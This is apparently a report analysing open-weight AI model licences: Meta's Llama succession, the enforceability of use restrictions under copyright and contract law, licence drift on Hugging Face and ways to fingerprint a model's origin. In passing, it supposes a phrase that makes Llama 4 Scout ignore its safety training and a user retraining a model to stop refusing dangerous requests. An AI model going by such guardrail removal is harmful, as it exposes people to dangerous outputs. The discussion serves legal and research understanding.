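Meta's website fits that reading. Its front page for developers now has the slogan "Your next build starts with Muse" and promotes Muse Spark 1.3. Llama 4 and Llama 3 are still in the menu, and Meta still offers Scout, Maverick and the safety filter Llama Guard 4 for download, but the site lists no newer Llama. By December 2026, twenty months had passed since the last major release, so the family looks finished in practice, although Meta hasn't announced its end.

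Meta returned to open weights under the Muse name. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the August release as a 30-billion-weight model that Meta distilled from Muse. According to Constellation Research, Meta said at the same time that it would release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2. A Llama user can therefore move to an open Meta model with a better licence, but work done on Llama's weights doesn't transfer to the new model.

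Without Meta, Llama's users can still run the models for as long as they have suitable hardware, fine-tune and compress them, improve the software around them and publish the results. Nvidia went further in 2025, when it restructured and retrained Llama 3 models to make its Llama Nemotron series. A group of volunteers with enough computers could also keep training Llama 4 on recent text to add information about events after its release.

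Volunteers can't rebuild Llama 4 from scratch without Meta's training data. They also can't produce an official successor, because Meta permits the Llama name only where its naming rule requires it. They could call a model "Llama Meadow", but Meta could object to "Llama 5" because that name would suggest Meta had made the model.

Repairs are also harder without the developer. If researchers found a phrase that makes Llama 4 Scout ignore its safety training, a volunteer could publish a corrected version the same week, but every user would have to hear about it, decide whether to trust it and install it. An official fix from Meta would also leave old copies unchanged until users replaced them, but far more people would notice and trust it.

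People who use Llama through another company's servers can lose access more easily than those with their own copies. In June 2025 GitHub (2025) retired three Llama 3 and 3.1 models from its service and told users to switch to newer Llama versions. Switching was easy while Meta was still releasing Llama models. When a provider drops Llama 4, it will have to send customers to another family. That may be some way off, since Microsoft's cloud catalogue still lists 40 Meta models.

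### How much successors are worth

Llama's history supports Nobel and colleagues' view that a developer has a monopoly on its models' successors. Thousands of people had the weights and the right to modify them, but there is still no Llama 5. Meta alone decided not to release one, without a lawsuit, a takedown or a change to anyone's licence.

Control over successors also lets a developer introduce terms that it could never impose on old copies. M2.7's licence was stricter than those of the models before it, yet MiniMax's model page showed 908,553 downloads in a month. The count doesn't show how many downloads were for commercial use, or how many people had read the licence. But a company with a public product can't easily ignore the new terms. Old Zhang's AI Learning reports that Ollama, which distributes and hosts open models, got a commercial licence before it offered M2.7 as a cloud service.

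Users can respond by forking the old version or moving to another family. The poster on Nvidia's forum proposed a fork after seeing M2.7's licence. MiniMax had described how an internal version of M2.7 improved itself by repeatedly testing and changing its own setup, and the poster suggested that volunteers could run a similar process on M2.5. Part of this is realistic because, according to MiniMax, the process included more than 100 rounds of optimising a "programming scaffold", the software that lets the model use tools and check its work. Outsiders can improve a scaffold without MiniMax's training data, but reproducing the training that changed M2.7's weights would be much harder.

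M2.5 is also less free to build on than the poster assumed. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* lists its licence as a modified MIT, but AboutCode's *MiniMax Model License M2.5* records a separate licence for the model in its GitHub repository. That licence bans military uses, lets MiniMax terminate it for breach and sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore. Anyone planning a fork would first have to find out which licence governs the weights.

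Switching families is usually more practical. The software firm that trained Alder's model on nursing textbooks still has the textbooks, so it can train a Qwen model on them instead. It can't transfer its old changes, because they fit only Alder's network, and it would have to repeat its tests for dangerous answers. That might take a few weeks and some rented processors. A hospital supplier that needs regulatory approval for each new model could face a much longer delay. CIW News notes that moving costs little for a company that only calls a model through an API, so MiniMax can lose customers as easily as it wins them.

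Withholding a successor hurts users most when it is far better than both their existing copy and the open alternatives. CIW News cites a VentureBeat report that M2.7 scored below M2.5 on at least one coding test, so a team that cared mainly about that kind of task lost little while MiniMax kept M2.7's weights closed.

A developer's strongest remaining power over a released model family is control over its official successors, but this gives it very little control over copies already in use. Meta could end the Llama line by moving its researchers to Muse, but a clinic that had already installed Llama 4 on its own server could keep using it.

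## Would a court enforce these terms?

If Meta learned that the clinic was using Llama 4 in a way the licence forbids, it could send a letter telling the clinic to stop. If the clinic refused, Meta would have to sue, and it would be far from certain to win. As of early December 2026, no court in any country appears to have ruled on a developer's own rights in weights it has openly released. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether standard open-source licences can govern weights at all. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) likewise reports no settled precedent on copyright in weights. It also reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences, which require so little of users that few disputes should arise. The uncertainty matters most for licences meant to control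 use or revenue, such as those for Llama 4, the older Gemma models, MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K3.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubt that most such terms would survive a lawsuit in the United States. They argue that a developer probably has no copyright in its weights and so has nothing to license. It would then have to rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Federal copyright law may override the contract even for those people.

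### Is there a copyright in the weights?

Copyright is valuable to a developer because it lets the developer sue anyone who copies, adapts or distributes the work without permission, even people who never agreed to any terms. A licence grants that permission. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them.

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated material requires a person to have had "creative control" over the work's expression. The Office compared someone typing a prompt to a customer who tells a commissioned artist what to depict but leaves the artist to decide how it looks. Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training too. Alder's engineers choose the data and the training method, but an algorithm, not an engineer, then sets the value of each of the model's 30 billion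 weights.

Weights may also be too functional for copyright protection. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system" or "method of operation", and a file of weights is arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

One objection is that a compiled program is also a file of numbers that makes a machine do something, and an American appeals court held in Apple v. Franklin (1983) that such a program can be copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates source code that a programmer wrote, so the numbers carry the programmer's expression. Model weights are not a translation of any text that someone wrote.

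A developer's lawyers might do better to compare the weights to a photograph. A camera records details mechanically, yet in 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, the costume and the lighting. Alder's staff also made many choices, and they may have written thousands of sample answers by hand. The law requires only a little creativity. But it is hard to point to any part of a weights file that expresses an engineer's choice, whereas the photographer's choices are visible in the picture. The argument looks stronger for a small model fine-tuned on handmade examples than for a general model trained on much of the web. Even for the small model, the developer would have to answer the objection about function.

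A developer could also try to claim copyright in the weights through the training data. Copyright can cover a creative selection of material even if the person who selected it owns none of the items. But most developers start with what they can scrape from the web and filter it automatically, which may not be creative enough. In Feist v. Rural (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect an ordinary telephone directory because compiling it took no creativity. Even if the dataset is protected, a file of weights doesn't resemble it in the way that an adaptation has to resemble the original.

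A developer could even train a model to memorise texts the developer had written, then claim that the weights contain copies of them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because authors are suing AI companies on the same theory. Courts in Munich and London have disagreed about that theory, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

The software that comes with the weights is the part of the release most likely to be protected by copyright. That copyright gives the developer little control, because other programs can load the weights. Someone who runs Alder's model with a different free program copies none of Alder's code.

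An American developer also has to apply to register its work with the Copyright Office before it can sue for infringement. Meta would therefore have to put the question of authorship to the office that wrote the 2023 guidance, although it could still sue if the office refused registration.

### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found a copyright in Alder's weights, Alder couldn't use it to enforce every line of its licence. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission itself, from covenants, which are promises the user makes in return for it. A user who breaks a condition is copying without permission and so infringes the copyright, whereas breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

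Open-source licences owe much of their legal force to Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008). Robert Jacobsen had released free model-railway software on terms that required anyone who redistributed it to keep the credits and describe their changes. A company copied some of the files into its own product without doing so. A federal appeals court held that these terms were conditions of the licence, so Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement even though he had charged nothing.

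In MDY v. Blizzard (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a licence term is copyright infringement only if the breach itself involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, banned bots in its terms, and MDY sold a program that played the game automatically. Players who used the bot broke their contract but didn't infringe the game's copyright. Without this rule, the court reasoned, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

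By that test, Alder's flow-down clause is probably a condition, because it governs redistribution. The ban on medical advice governs what people do with the model's answers, so it looks like a covenant, as do most of the terms in developers' acceptable use policies. So even if Henderson and Lemley are wrong about copyright, a developer may have to enforce its use restrictions through contract law.

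### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States comes from the states, and federal law overrides, or "preempts," state law that conflicts with it. The Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are "equivalent" to copyright, and courts have applied that rule even to material that copyright doesn't protect. If Congress has left everyone free to copy a list of facts, a state can't give one company the exclusive right to copy it.

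Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contract can create such an equivalent right. ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996) is the leading case in developers' favour. ProCD sold telephone listings on CD-ROM, with a licence in the box that limited the cheaper version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and sold access to the listings online. The court assumed that the listings had no copyright and enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while copyright binds everyone. MiniMax is in a similar position with M2.7, since it has data that may lack copyright and a take-it-or-leave-it licence that bans commercial use.

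The federal appeals court in New York ruled the other way in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of use. Genius didn't own the lyrics. The court rejected its contract claim as an attempt to control reproduction, which copyright law governs.

A San Francisco judge, William Alsup, went further in X Corp. v. Bright Data (May 2024). Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, which X's terms forbade. X didn't own its users' posts either. Alsup asked whether enforcing the terms would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve with copyright law, and found that it would do so in three ways:

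- X would gain a right to exclude people from posts that still belonged to its users.
- Bright Data would lose the defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission.
- X would control material, such as user names and counts of likes, that Congress had left free for everyone.

Alsup wrote that X was building "its own private copyright system". The law firm Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) describes the decision as arguably a significant departure from many years of case law. Guy Rub, a law professor who specialises in this conflict, welcomed the decision in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

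Other judges don't have to follow Alsup. In March 2026, another judge in the same federal district held that copyright law didn't displace Reddit's claims against Anthropic for breach of contract and several other wrongs, and sent the case back to state court. According to Crowell's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*, the ruling relied largely on Reddit's user agreement and its technical safeguards. The ruling is probably the best recent news for a developer that wants to enforce its terms, but it may not settle Alsup's point. A federal defence doesn't normally move a case from state to federal court, so Anthropic might still be able to argue in state court that Reddit's terms obstruct copyright law.

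The outcome could therefore depend on where a developer sues. In 2017 Rub counted the Ninth Circuit among five federal appeals courts that generally let contracts stand, but Henderson and Lemley list the Second and Sixth Circuits, and "perhaps" the Ninth, as having rejected that approach. Meta's Llama licence specifies the law and courts of California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, where the law is least clear.

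The arguments against enforcement can also undercut each other. The Copyright Act overrides state law only for the kinds of work it covers. If weights are only a method of operation, a developer could reply that they fall outside the Act, so it doesn't affect a contract about them. An appeals court accepted similar reasoning about ideas in Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group (2004). Henderson and Lemley think that case was wrongly decided, but they acknowledge that no court has settled how preemption applies to machine-produced works.

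### Bans on competing and bans on harm

Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least likely to enforce bans on building competing models. Such a ban restricts how people copy a model's outputs and what they make from them, which is what copyright controls when it applies. The older Gemma terms cover models distilled from outputs that Google doesn't claim to own. Google's position is therefore close to that of Genius, which sued over lyrics it didn't own. Meta's naming rule for models trained on Llama 4's outputs seems to have the same weakness.

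These bans may also be unenforceable under competition law or public policy. In Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from developing rival software for 99 years. A judge might also be unsympathetic to an AI company that calls its own training on other people's writing fair use while forbidding others to train on its model's answers. Henderson and Lemley see "a certain hypocrisy" in this.

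A ban on harmful uses is easier to defend because it targets the purpose of the use. If Alder forbids impersonating real people, it is protecting privacy and reputation, which are not the interests copyright protects. Courts that look for an "extra element" beyond copying could find one in such a ban, and even Alsup accepted that copyright law does not override state privacy laws. Henderson and Lemley think that narrow, specific bans could survive, though they warn that Alsup's reasoning might defeat some of those too. Alder's ban on medical advice would be a poor test case because it is broad, and Henderson and Lemley consider blanket bans on AI for medical diagnosis arguably harmful.

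Whether a court would enforce a limit on commercial use is harder to predict. A court that followed ProCD would almost certainly do so. Even some courts that readily override contracts have enforced promises to pay, and a developer could present a non-commercial licence as a free trial for people who haven't paid yet. The M2.7 licence doesn't fit that description well, because it sets no price and lets MiniMax refuse permission to anyone. Henderson and Lemley point out that a company that wants payment can charge for the model.

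They also suspect that companies will be much quicker to sue over competition than over harm. If so, developers will be most eager to enforce the terms that courts are least likely to uphold.

### Two users with the same file

Birch and Cedar are start-ups that each want to build a symptom checker. Birch ticks "accept" on Alder's official page and downloads the model. Cedar gets an identical file from a mirror, a copy that somebody else uploaded without the licence. Both companies break Alder's ban on medical advice, and both call their product "Alder Doctor".

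| Alder's claim | Birch, which clicked "accept" | Cedar, which used the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Probably a valid agreement, but federal law may override the ban | No agreement, so no claim |
| Copyright, if weights have none | No claim | No claim |
| Copyright, if a court recognises one | Probably no claim over medical advice, because the ban is a covenant | A possible claim over the copying itself, because Cedar may have had no permission |
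| Trademark | A good claim over the product's name | The same claim |
| Trade secret | No claim, because Alder published the weights | No claim |

Birch's click matters a great deal because American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user has to accept before going on. The Ninth Circuit doesn't enforce "browsewrap" terms, which sit somewhere on a website and are meant to bind every visitor. Courts judge case by case the pages that fall between the two, where a notice next to the sign-in button says that users agree to the terms by continuing. The official pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion use a clickwrap, as Henderson and Lemley note, but people regularly upload the same models elsewhere with the terms altered or missing.

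Cedar saw no terms and clicked nothing. In January 2024 another California court rejected a claim by Meta for much the same reason. Bright Data had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in, so Meta's terms didn't cover what it did. If the mirror had included the licence file and Cedar had read it, Alder could argue that Cedar accepted the terms by using the model. That argument would have some force, but less than if Cedar had clicked to accept them.

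Alder might have a claim against whoever put up the mirror. That person may have accepted the licence, and uploading the model without it breaks the flow-down clause. But the uploader could be a student with no money or an anonymous account, and suing them wouldn't stop Cedar. Courts dislike restrictions that bind each new owner of a thing, and they are especially unlikely to allow them when the developer may never have owned it.

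If copyright protects the weights, Cedar could be worse off than Birch. Birch has a licence that let it copy the weights. Cedar might not, and then its download would itself be an infringement, whatever it used the model for. Without copyright, Alder would have little legal recourse against Cedar. No court has decided whether copyright protects model weights.

Suppose Cedar also retrains the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Alder might try two federal statutes that don't depend on a contract. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office said in 2024 that bypassing a model's guardrails doesn't count. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids hacking. Since Van Buren v. United States (2021), it hasn't covered people who misuse something they were allowed to access, and Cedar has the whole model on its own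 machine.

Even if Alder won against Birch, it might recover little money. A court usually measures contract damages by what the claimant lost, and Alder gave the model away. If Birch's advice injures a patient, the patient suffers the loss. A reader commenting on SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson’s “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions”* predicted that damages for breaking a use policy would usually be zero for this reason. The reader added that a developer could still ask for an injunction, an order to stop. An injunction would be useful against Birch because it has a business address.

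### What would strengthen a developer's case

Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may be enforceable against a user who agreed to them, especially in courts that follow ProCD. A developer can probably best protect its terms by getting a signature. Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from a deal that two sophisticated companies negotiate at arm's length. Moonshot's K3 licence requires larger inference providers to enter a separate agreement, which pushes them toward that kind of deal. Once a provider signs, Moonshot has an ordinary commercial contract, and the copyright status of the weights matters much less. Against a provider that sells access without signing, Moonshot would have to rely on its public licence.

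Open-source lawyers are also testing whether a licence can be enforced purely as a contract. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio for failing to release source code as the GPL, a common open-source licence, requires. It asked the court to order Vizio to hand over the code and made no copyright claim. *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (Meeker, 2024) reports that Vizio tried to move the case to federal court as a copyright matter and lost, and that the case was awaiting trial in state court in May 2024. The contract theory would suit a developer with no copyright in its weights. But the software in Vizio's televisions is copyrighted, so even a win for the Conservancy wouldn't show that a licence can be enforced when there is no copyright.

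Some AI researchers support use restrictions. Daniel McDuff and colleagues, for example, have called for developers to standardise them. Standardisation may make licences clearer, but it doesn't resolve the legal objections.

### Trademarks and trade secrets

Alder's most dependable claim is over the name "Alder Doctor." Trademark law protects buyers from confusion about who made or endorsed a product. The claim doesn't depend on who owns the weights, who clicked "accept" or where the file came from, so Alder can use it against Cedar as easily as against Birch.

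Trademark law protects little more than the name. Cedar could rename its product and carry on. Cedar could also say truthfully that the product runs on a model from Alder, because the law lets people use a trademarked name to refer to the thing it belongs to.

Trademark law is also little help to a developer that wants credit. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company didn't break trademark law when it repackaged a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own work. The Court reasoned that trademark law covers who produced the physical goods, not who created their content. A company that hides its use of Kimi has probably not infringed Moonshot's trademark either. Moonshot would have to rely on the display clause in its licence, which raises doubts about both contract and copyright.

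Meta risks losing the "Llama" trademark through its own naming rule. Under US law, a trademark owner can lose its rights if it lets others use the name without checking the quality of what they sell. The rule puts "Llama" on many outside developers' models, and Meta would find it hard to show that it supervises them all.

Trade secret law protects a model's weights only before release. If an employee posted Alder 2 online a month before its launch, Alder could sue the employee, and perhaps a company that used the file knowing where it came from. Once Alder publishes the weights, they are no longer secret. Training data and code that Alder keeps private can stay protected, but the law allows people to study a published model and work out how it was made.

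### Courts outside the United States

The closest ruling comes from China. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has a filter that turns live video of people into cartoon characters. Douyin's owner trained the filter's model on characters that artists drew by hand. A rival app, B612, launched a filter like it, and the court found that the two models were very similar in architecture and in the data of some layers. B612's operator, Yiruike, offered no evidence of substantial differences.

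On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment against Yiruike under China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* reports that the court protected the model's architecture and parameters because the owner had invested heavily in them and gained a market advantage, but did not protect them under copyright law. The court has since presented the decision as a landmark, according to China Daily's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court highlights landmark cases to bolster tech innovation*.

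This kind of claim needs no contract, so it could in principle reach a competitor that got the weights from a mirror, which might matter to Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot. But in the Beijing case, Douyin's owner had used its model inside its own app and never invited anyone to copy it. A developer that publishes weights has permitted the public to use them, at least on some terms. It would have to show that breaking those terms was dishonest competition, which the Beijing court didn't have to decide.

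The European Union gives database makers a special right that the United States lacks. It protects substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data and requires no creativity. A French developer such as Mistral might be able to claim it for a training dataset. The right fits model weights poorly, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. The right is also mainly for makers based in Europe, so it would be of little use to Meta or Alibaba.

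Contract looks more promising in Europe. In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), a price-comparison site had ticked a box accepting Ryanair's terms, then collected its flight data. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protects a database, EU database law doesn't stop its owner from restricting its use by contract, though national law still might. This is nearly the reverse of Alsup's reasoning. A European court might let Alder enforce its licence against Birch because no database right applied. Alder still couldn't enforce it against Cedar, which never accepted the terms.

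India has no equivalent of the American conflict between state and federal law, but SpicyIP argues that Indian courts still have strong grounds to refuse to enforce terms that prohibit uses the country's copyright statute allows. Disputes over a licence with an arbitration clause, such as MiniMax's for M2.5, may never reach a public court in any country.

### Terms that work without a court

When Henderson and Lemley wrote their article in 2025, no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its licence terms, despite plenty of chances to do so. The terms of Stable Diffusion forbid uses that harass people, yet its developers haven't sued any of the many people who made fake intimate images with it. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that offer such images, but as a public prosecutor, not to enforce a licence. Meta sent copyright notices over copies of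 its first Llama model in 2023 and then gave up.

They suggest that the companies may be protecting themselves by not suing. An AI company that scrapes the web benefits when courts refuse to enforce websites' terms. If Anthropic or Google persuaded a judge that a click binds a user to a ban on training, every newspaper and forum with a similar ban could cite the judgment against them. A developer that sued and lost would also show publicly that its licence is unenforceable. Until someone sues, cautious users have to assume that the licence might be enforceable.

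Many companies act on a developer's terms without waiting for a court to rule on them. Civitai, for example, suspended its Stable Diffusion 3 models, and Ollama got a commercial licence for M2.7. A business with customers and investors may prefer to pay or switch models rather than spend two years winning a lawsuit.

The law professors John Newman and Andres Sawicki examined 86 generative AI tools for *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) and found that every one came with terms. Most were one-sided, and the overwhelming majority let the provider change them at any time. Newman and Sawicki argue that terms like these can influence people even without legal force, and they cite evidence from employment. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop workers from joining a competitor, but employers there went on using them. A 2020 study by Evan Starr and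 colleagues found that such clauses discourage workers from moving to rivals even where courts won't enforce them. Most people aren't lawyers, so a clause their employer points out is enough to create doubt.

Making people read the terms may not help. Newman and Sawicki cite an experiment by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which people who saw an unenforceable term became more likely to believe it was enforceable. They therefore argue that legislators who want to get rid of a bad term should consider fining companies that use it, because declaring it void may leave much of its effect in place.

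The comparison with employment is limited because an employer knows its workers' names and can give them a bad reference, while Alder doesn't know who Cedar is. Doubtful terms probably have the most effect on companies and universities, which have legal departments and something to lose, and the least on anonymous users who intend harm. Henderson and Lemley worry about this pattern in safety research. Llama 3.2's use policy bans circumventing safety measures, with no exception for researchers acting in good faith. A university team that wants to test how easily someone could remove those measures may drop the project on a lawyer's advice, even though anyone who wants an unrestricted model can download one.

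Governments, like cautious users, can make the mistake of taking licences at face value. For example, California requires developers to revoke a licence in some circumstances, but revoking it achieves little if the user never needed one.

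## Do downstream users obey the licences, and what happens when they do not?

A licence that no court has tested can still work if people follow it. Researchers have tried to measure compliance by tracing models from Hugging Face into the applications and derivatives built from them. The most alarming results come from comparing licence labels, but people are often allowed to use a different label.

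### From models to applications

In the largest study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), Jewitt, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada collected licence data on 1.6 million Hugging Face models. They traced only the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", searching for each one's full name in Python files on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. They then analysed the code to check that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in use across about 136,000 repositories. They used a program called ScanCode to identify the licences in each repository.

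The group classed MIT and Apache 2.0 as permissive and put licences written for models, with terms such as use restrictions, in a separate category. They then used a compatibility table to check whether each application's licence conflicted with the model's, and flagged 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application (35.5%). When a model had a model-specific licence, only 0.4% of applications had a licence in the same category, and nearly all the others had permissive licences.

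Most of the 35.5% comes from 109,214 links in which a model with a model-specific licence led to an application with a permissive one. Without those links, the rate would be about 5%. The group also ran the links through two older compatibility tables, which flagged 3.2% and 1.1%. The makers of those tables designed them for ordinary software and didn't account for use restrictions, so the lower rates aren't more accurate. But the result depends on whether an MIT-licensed application that uses a Llama model counts as a violation.

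An application that loads a model often shouldn't have to carry the model's licence terms. Suppose a student writes a note-taking program that loads Alder's model and publishes the code under MIT. The student can license their own code however they like. The repository contains the model's name but not its 60 gigabytes of weights, which anyone who runs the program downloads from Alder's page, where Alder can show them its terms. The student hasn't given anyone a copy of the model, so a flow-down clause that covers redistribution wouldn't apply. Jewitt and colleagues note that an application's code can have a different licence from the model's, although they say model licences commonly require the application to include the original terms.

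Their figures are better evidence that people further down the chain don't hear about the restrictions. The same group's second study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. Model-specific licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. That is ten times the earlier figure, probably because the samples differ. The new sample is limited to models with declared training data, which about 7% of Hugging Face models have.

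StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a licence that forbids certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used it and had an identifiable licence, 314 had no model-specific licence. Someone who turned one of those applications into a product would, in most cases, see a permissive licence with no list of forbidden uses, and would have to look up StarCoder separately to find them. Jewitt and colleagues also found an application, ai-gradio, that loads a model whose licence bans commercial use. The application declares no licence of its own, so a company that used it would get no warning of the ban. People can be unaware of a restriction even if nobody has broken the licence.

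A code repository also can't show whether people obey most of the terms that matter to developers. The "Built with Llama" notice belongs on a website or in a product, which may have no public code. Checking a repository for a copy of Llama's licence doesn't reveal whether the model is used harmlessly or for fraud.

### From models to modified models

Derivatives are a better test because someone who uploads a modified model usually does pass on weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders can name the model they started from, and the researchers used those declarations to build family trees. They compared the licence labels of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that the label changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

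The licence changes had a clear direction. The researchers arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Gemma and Llama licences came near the start, and Apache 2.0 and several Creative Commons licences came later. Models under Google's Gemma terms most often changed to Apache or MIT licences.

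This kind of licence drift, in which terms loosen as a model is passed on, probably breaks Google's flow-down clause, because an Apache label implies that the model has no use restrictions.

But not all 48,000 cases are violations. A change from MIT to Apache follows the researchers' ordering but doesn't free anyone from a use restriction, and someone who modifies an Apache model may put stricter terms on their own version. Some pages with the wrong label may include the right licence file. The count also misses people who never declare a parent model, who may have the most to hide.

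The other 85% of links kept the parent's label, a much higher rate than the 0.4% for applications, but this average is weak evidence of how people treat the Llama or Gemma terms. More than 60% of the licences that uploaders report are permissive, and keeping an Apache label is no burden to someone modifying a model.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain much of the licence drift. A derivative's model card, the page that describes it, is on average about half as long as its parent model's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card whose wording marks it as automatically generated. Someone who lets training software write the card may not have thought about the licence.

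Some people who modify a model may also be unsure whether its licence covers what they made. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that "derivative" could cover much more for models than for software, including a model's outputs or another model trained on them. A program that compares licence labels can't determine whether the licence covers such cases.

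### Permissive licences without the text

Even permissive licences require people to pass on the licence text and notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) studied supply chains in which the dataset, model and application each had a permissive label (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD). They checked whether each repository contained a nearly complete licence text and a copyright notice.

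| What the group checked | Number with a permissive label | Number with both the text and a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 23 (2.3%) |
| Models | 4,077 | 132 (3.2%) |
| Applications | 16,408 | 12,172 (74.2%) |

Well-known organisations did no better. The group looked at 462 models and datasets from the 15 verified Hugging Face organisations with the most followers, and only seven of these releases had both documents. Intel, Ai2 and Microsoft included the licence text with some of their releases, and the other twelve never did.

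Those releases don't necessarily break any licence. A company that owns a model can publish it without the licence text, because the duty to include it falls on people who receive a copy and pass it on. The gap has more to do with the two sites' conventions, since GitHub users usually put a licence file in the main folder, while Hugging Face users usually name the licence in the model card's settings.

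The missing text does cause trouble for recipients, who can't preserve a copyright notice they never got. Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence and leave the user with no permission. This seems too pessimistic where the owner chose the label. A company that had tagged its own model "apache-2.0" would struggle to persuade a judge that users shouldn't have relied on the tag. The risk is greater when a stranger uploaded the file, because a stranger can't grant rights that belong to someone else.

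The group found that when a model did have both documents, applications preserved its copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%. Again, many of these applications may only name the model and download it later, in which case they had no copy to attach a notice to. The search also missed reworded notices and some files with unusual names. In a check of 380 applications, it missed every licence in 15% of them.

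The studies show that licence restrictions and credits are usually lost as a model is passed on. They don't show how many people break a licence, and they contain almost no evidence on harmful use. To measure violations, researchers would have to identify which finished products contain or run a restricted model, then check each product against that model's licence.

### How a developer can recognise its model

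A developer has to know that a product uses its model before it can complain. This is fairly easy to find out when the other company publishes its weights, because they normally come with a configuration file that software uses to load them, and the file often includes the name of the original architecture. It is harder when the model runs on the company's own servers and outsiders see only its answers.

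Users can sometimes identify the model behind a product by routing its traffic through a tool that displays each request. A program that calls a model over the internet usually includes the model's identifier in these requests. The identifier isn't proof, because a company can call its model anything, but few companies would falsely label their own model as someone else's.

Another clue is the tokenizer, which splits text into the chunks, or tokens, that a language model reads. Tokenizers from different model families often split the same sentence in different places. If a product reports how many tokens it used, a tester can send it hundreds of odd strings and compare the counts with those from Kimi's tokenizer. A perfect match would strongly suggest that the product uses the same tokenizer. It would be weaker evidence that the product uses Kimi's weights, since a company can borrow a tokenizer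 and train a new model from scratch.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a statistical test that compares how often two models choose the same next token, using unrelated models as controls. If the suspected model agrees with the developer's model much more often than the controls do, the two are probably related. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. Adding prompts made the test less precise, because it began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models.

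A newer test looks for shared mistakes. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) takes its name from the study of old manuscripts, in which scholars work out who copied whom from the variants that copies inherit. It works as follows:

1. The tester gives the developer's model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, rotating the order of the answers so that a preference for "A" doesn't distort the result.
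2. The tester keeps questions that the model consistently and confidently gets wrong, and on which an unrelated model seldom picks the same wrong answer.
3. The 40 best questions become the model's fingerprint.
4. The tester puts those questions to the suspect, again in every rotation, and counts how often it gives the same wrong answers.

In one example, the fingerprint came from Qwen-2.5-7B. A version of that model trained to follow instructions made the same choice on 39 of the 40 questions, while a smaller model from the later Qwen3 series did so on only 10.

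Zhang and colleagues tried the test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs by mistake, the test identified 87.8% of the related ones. It identified 93.5% in another trial, where the suspected models had different instructions or settings, or could look up documents before answering. Checking a suspected model took 38 seconds.

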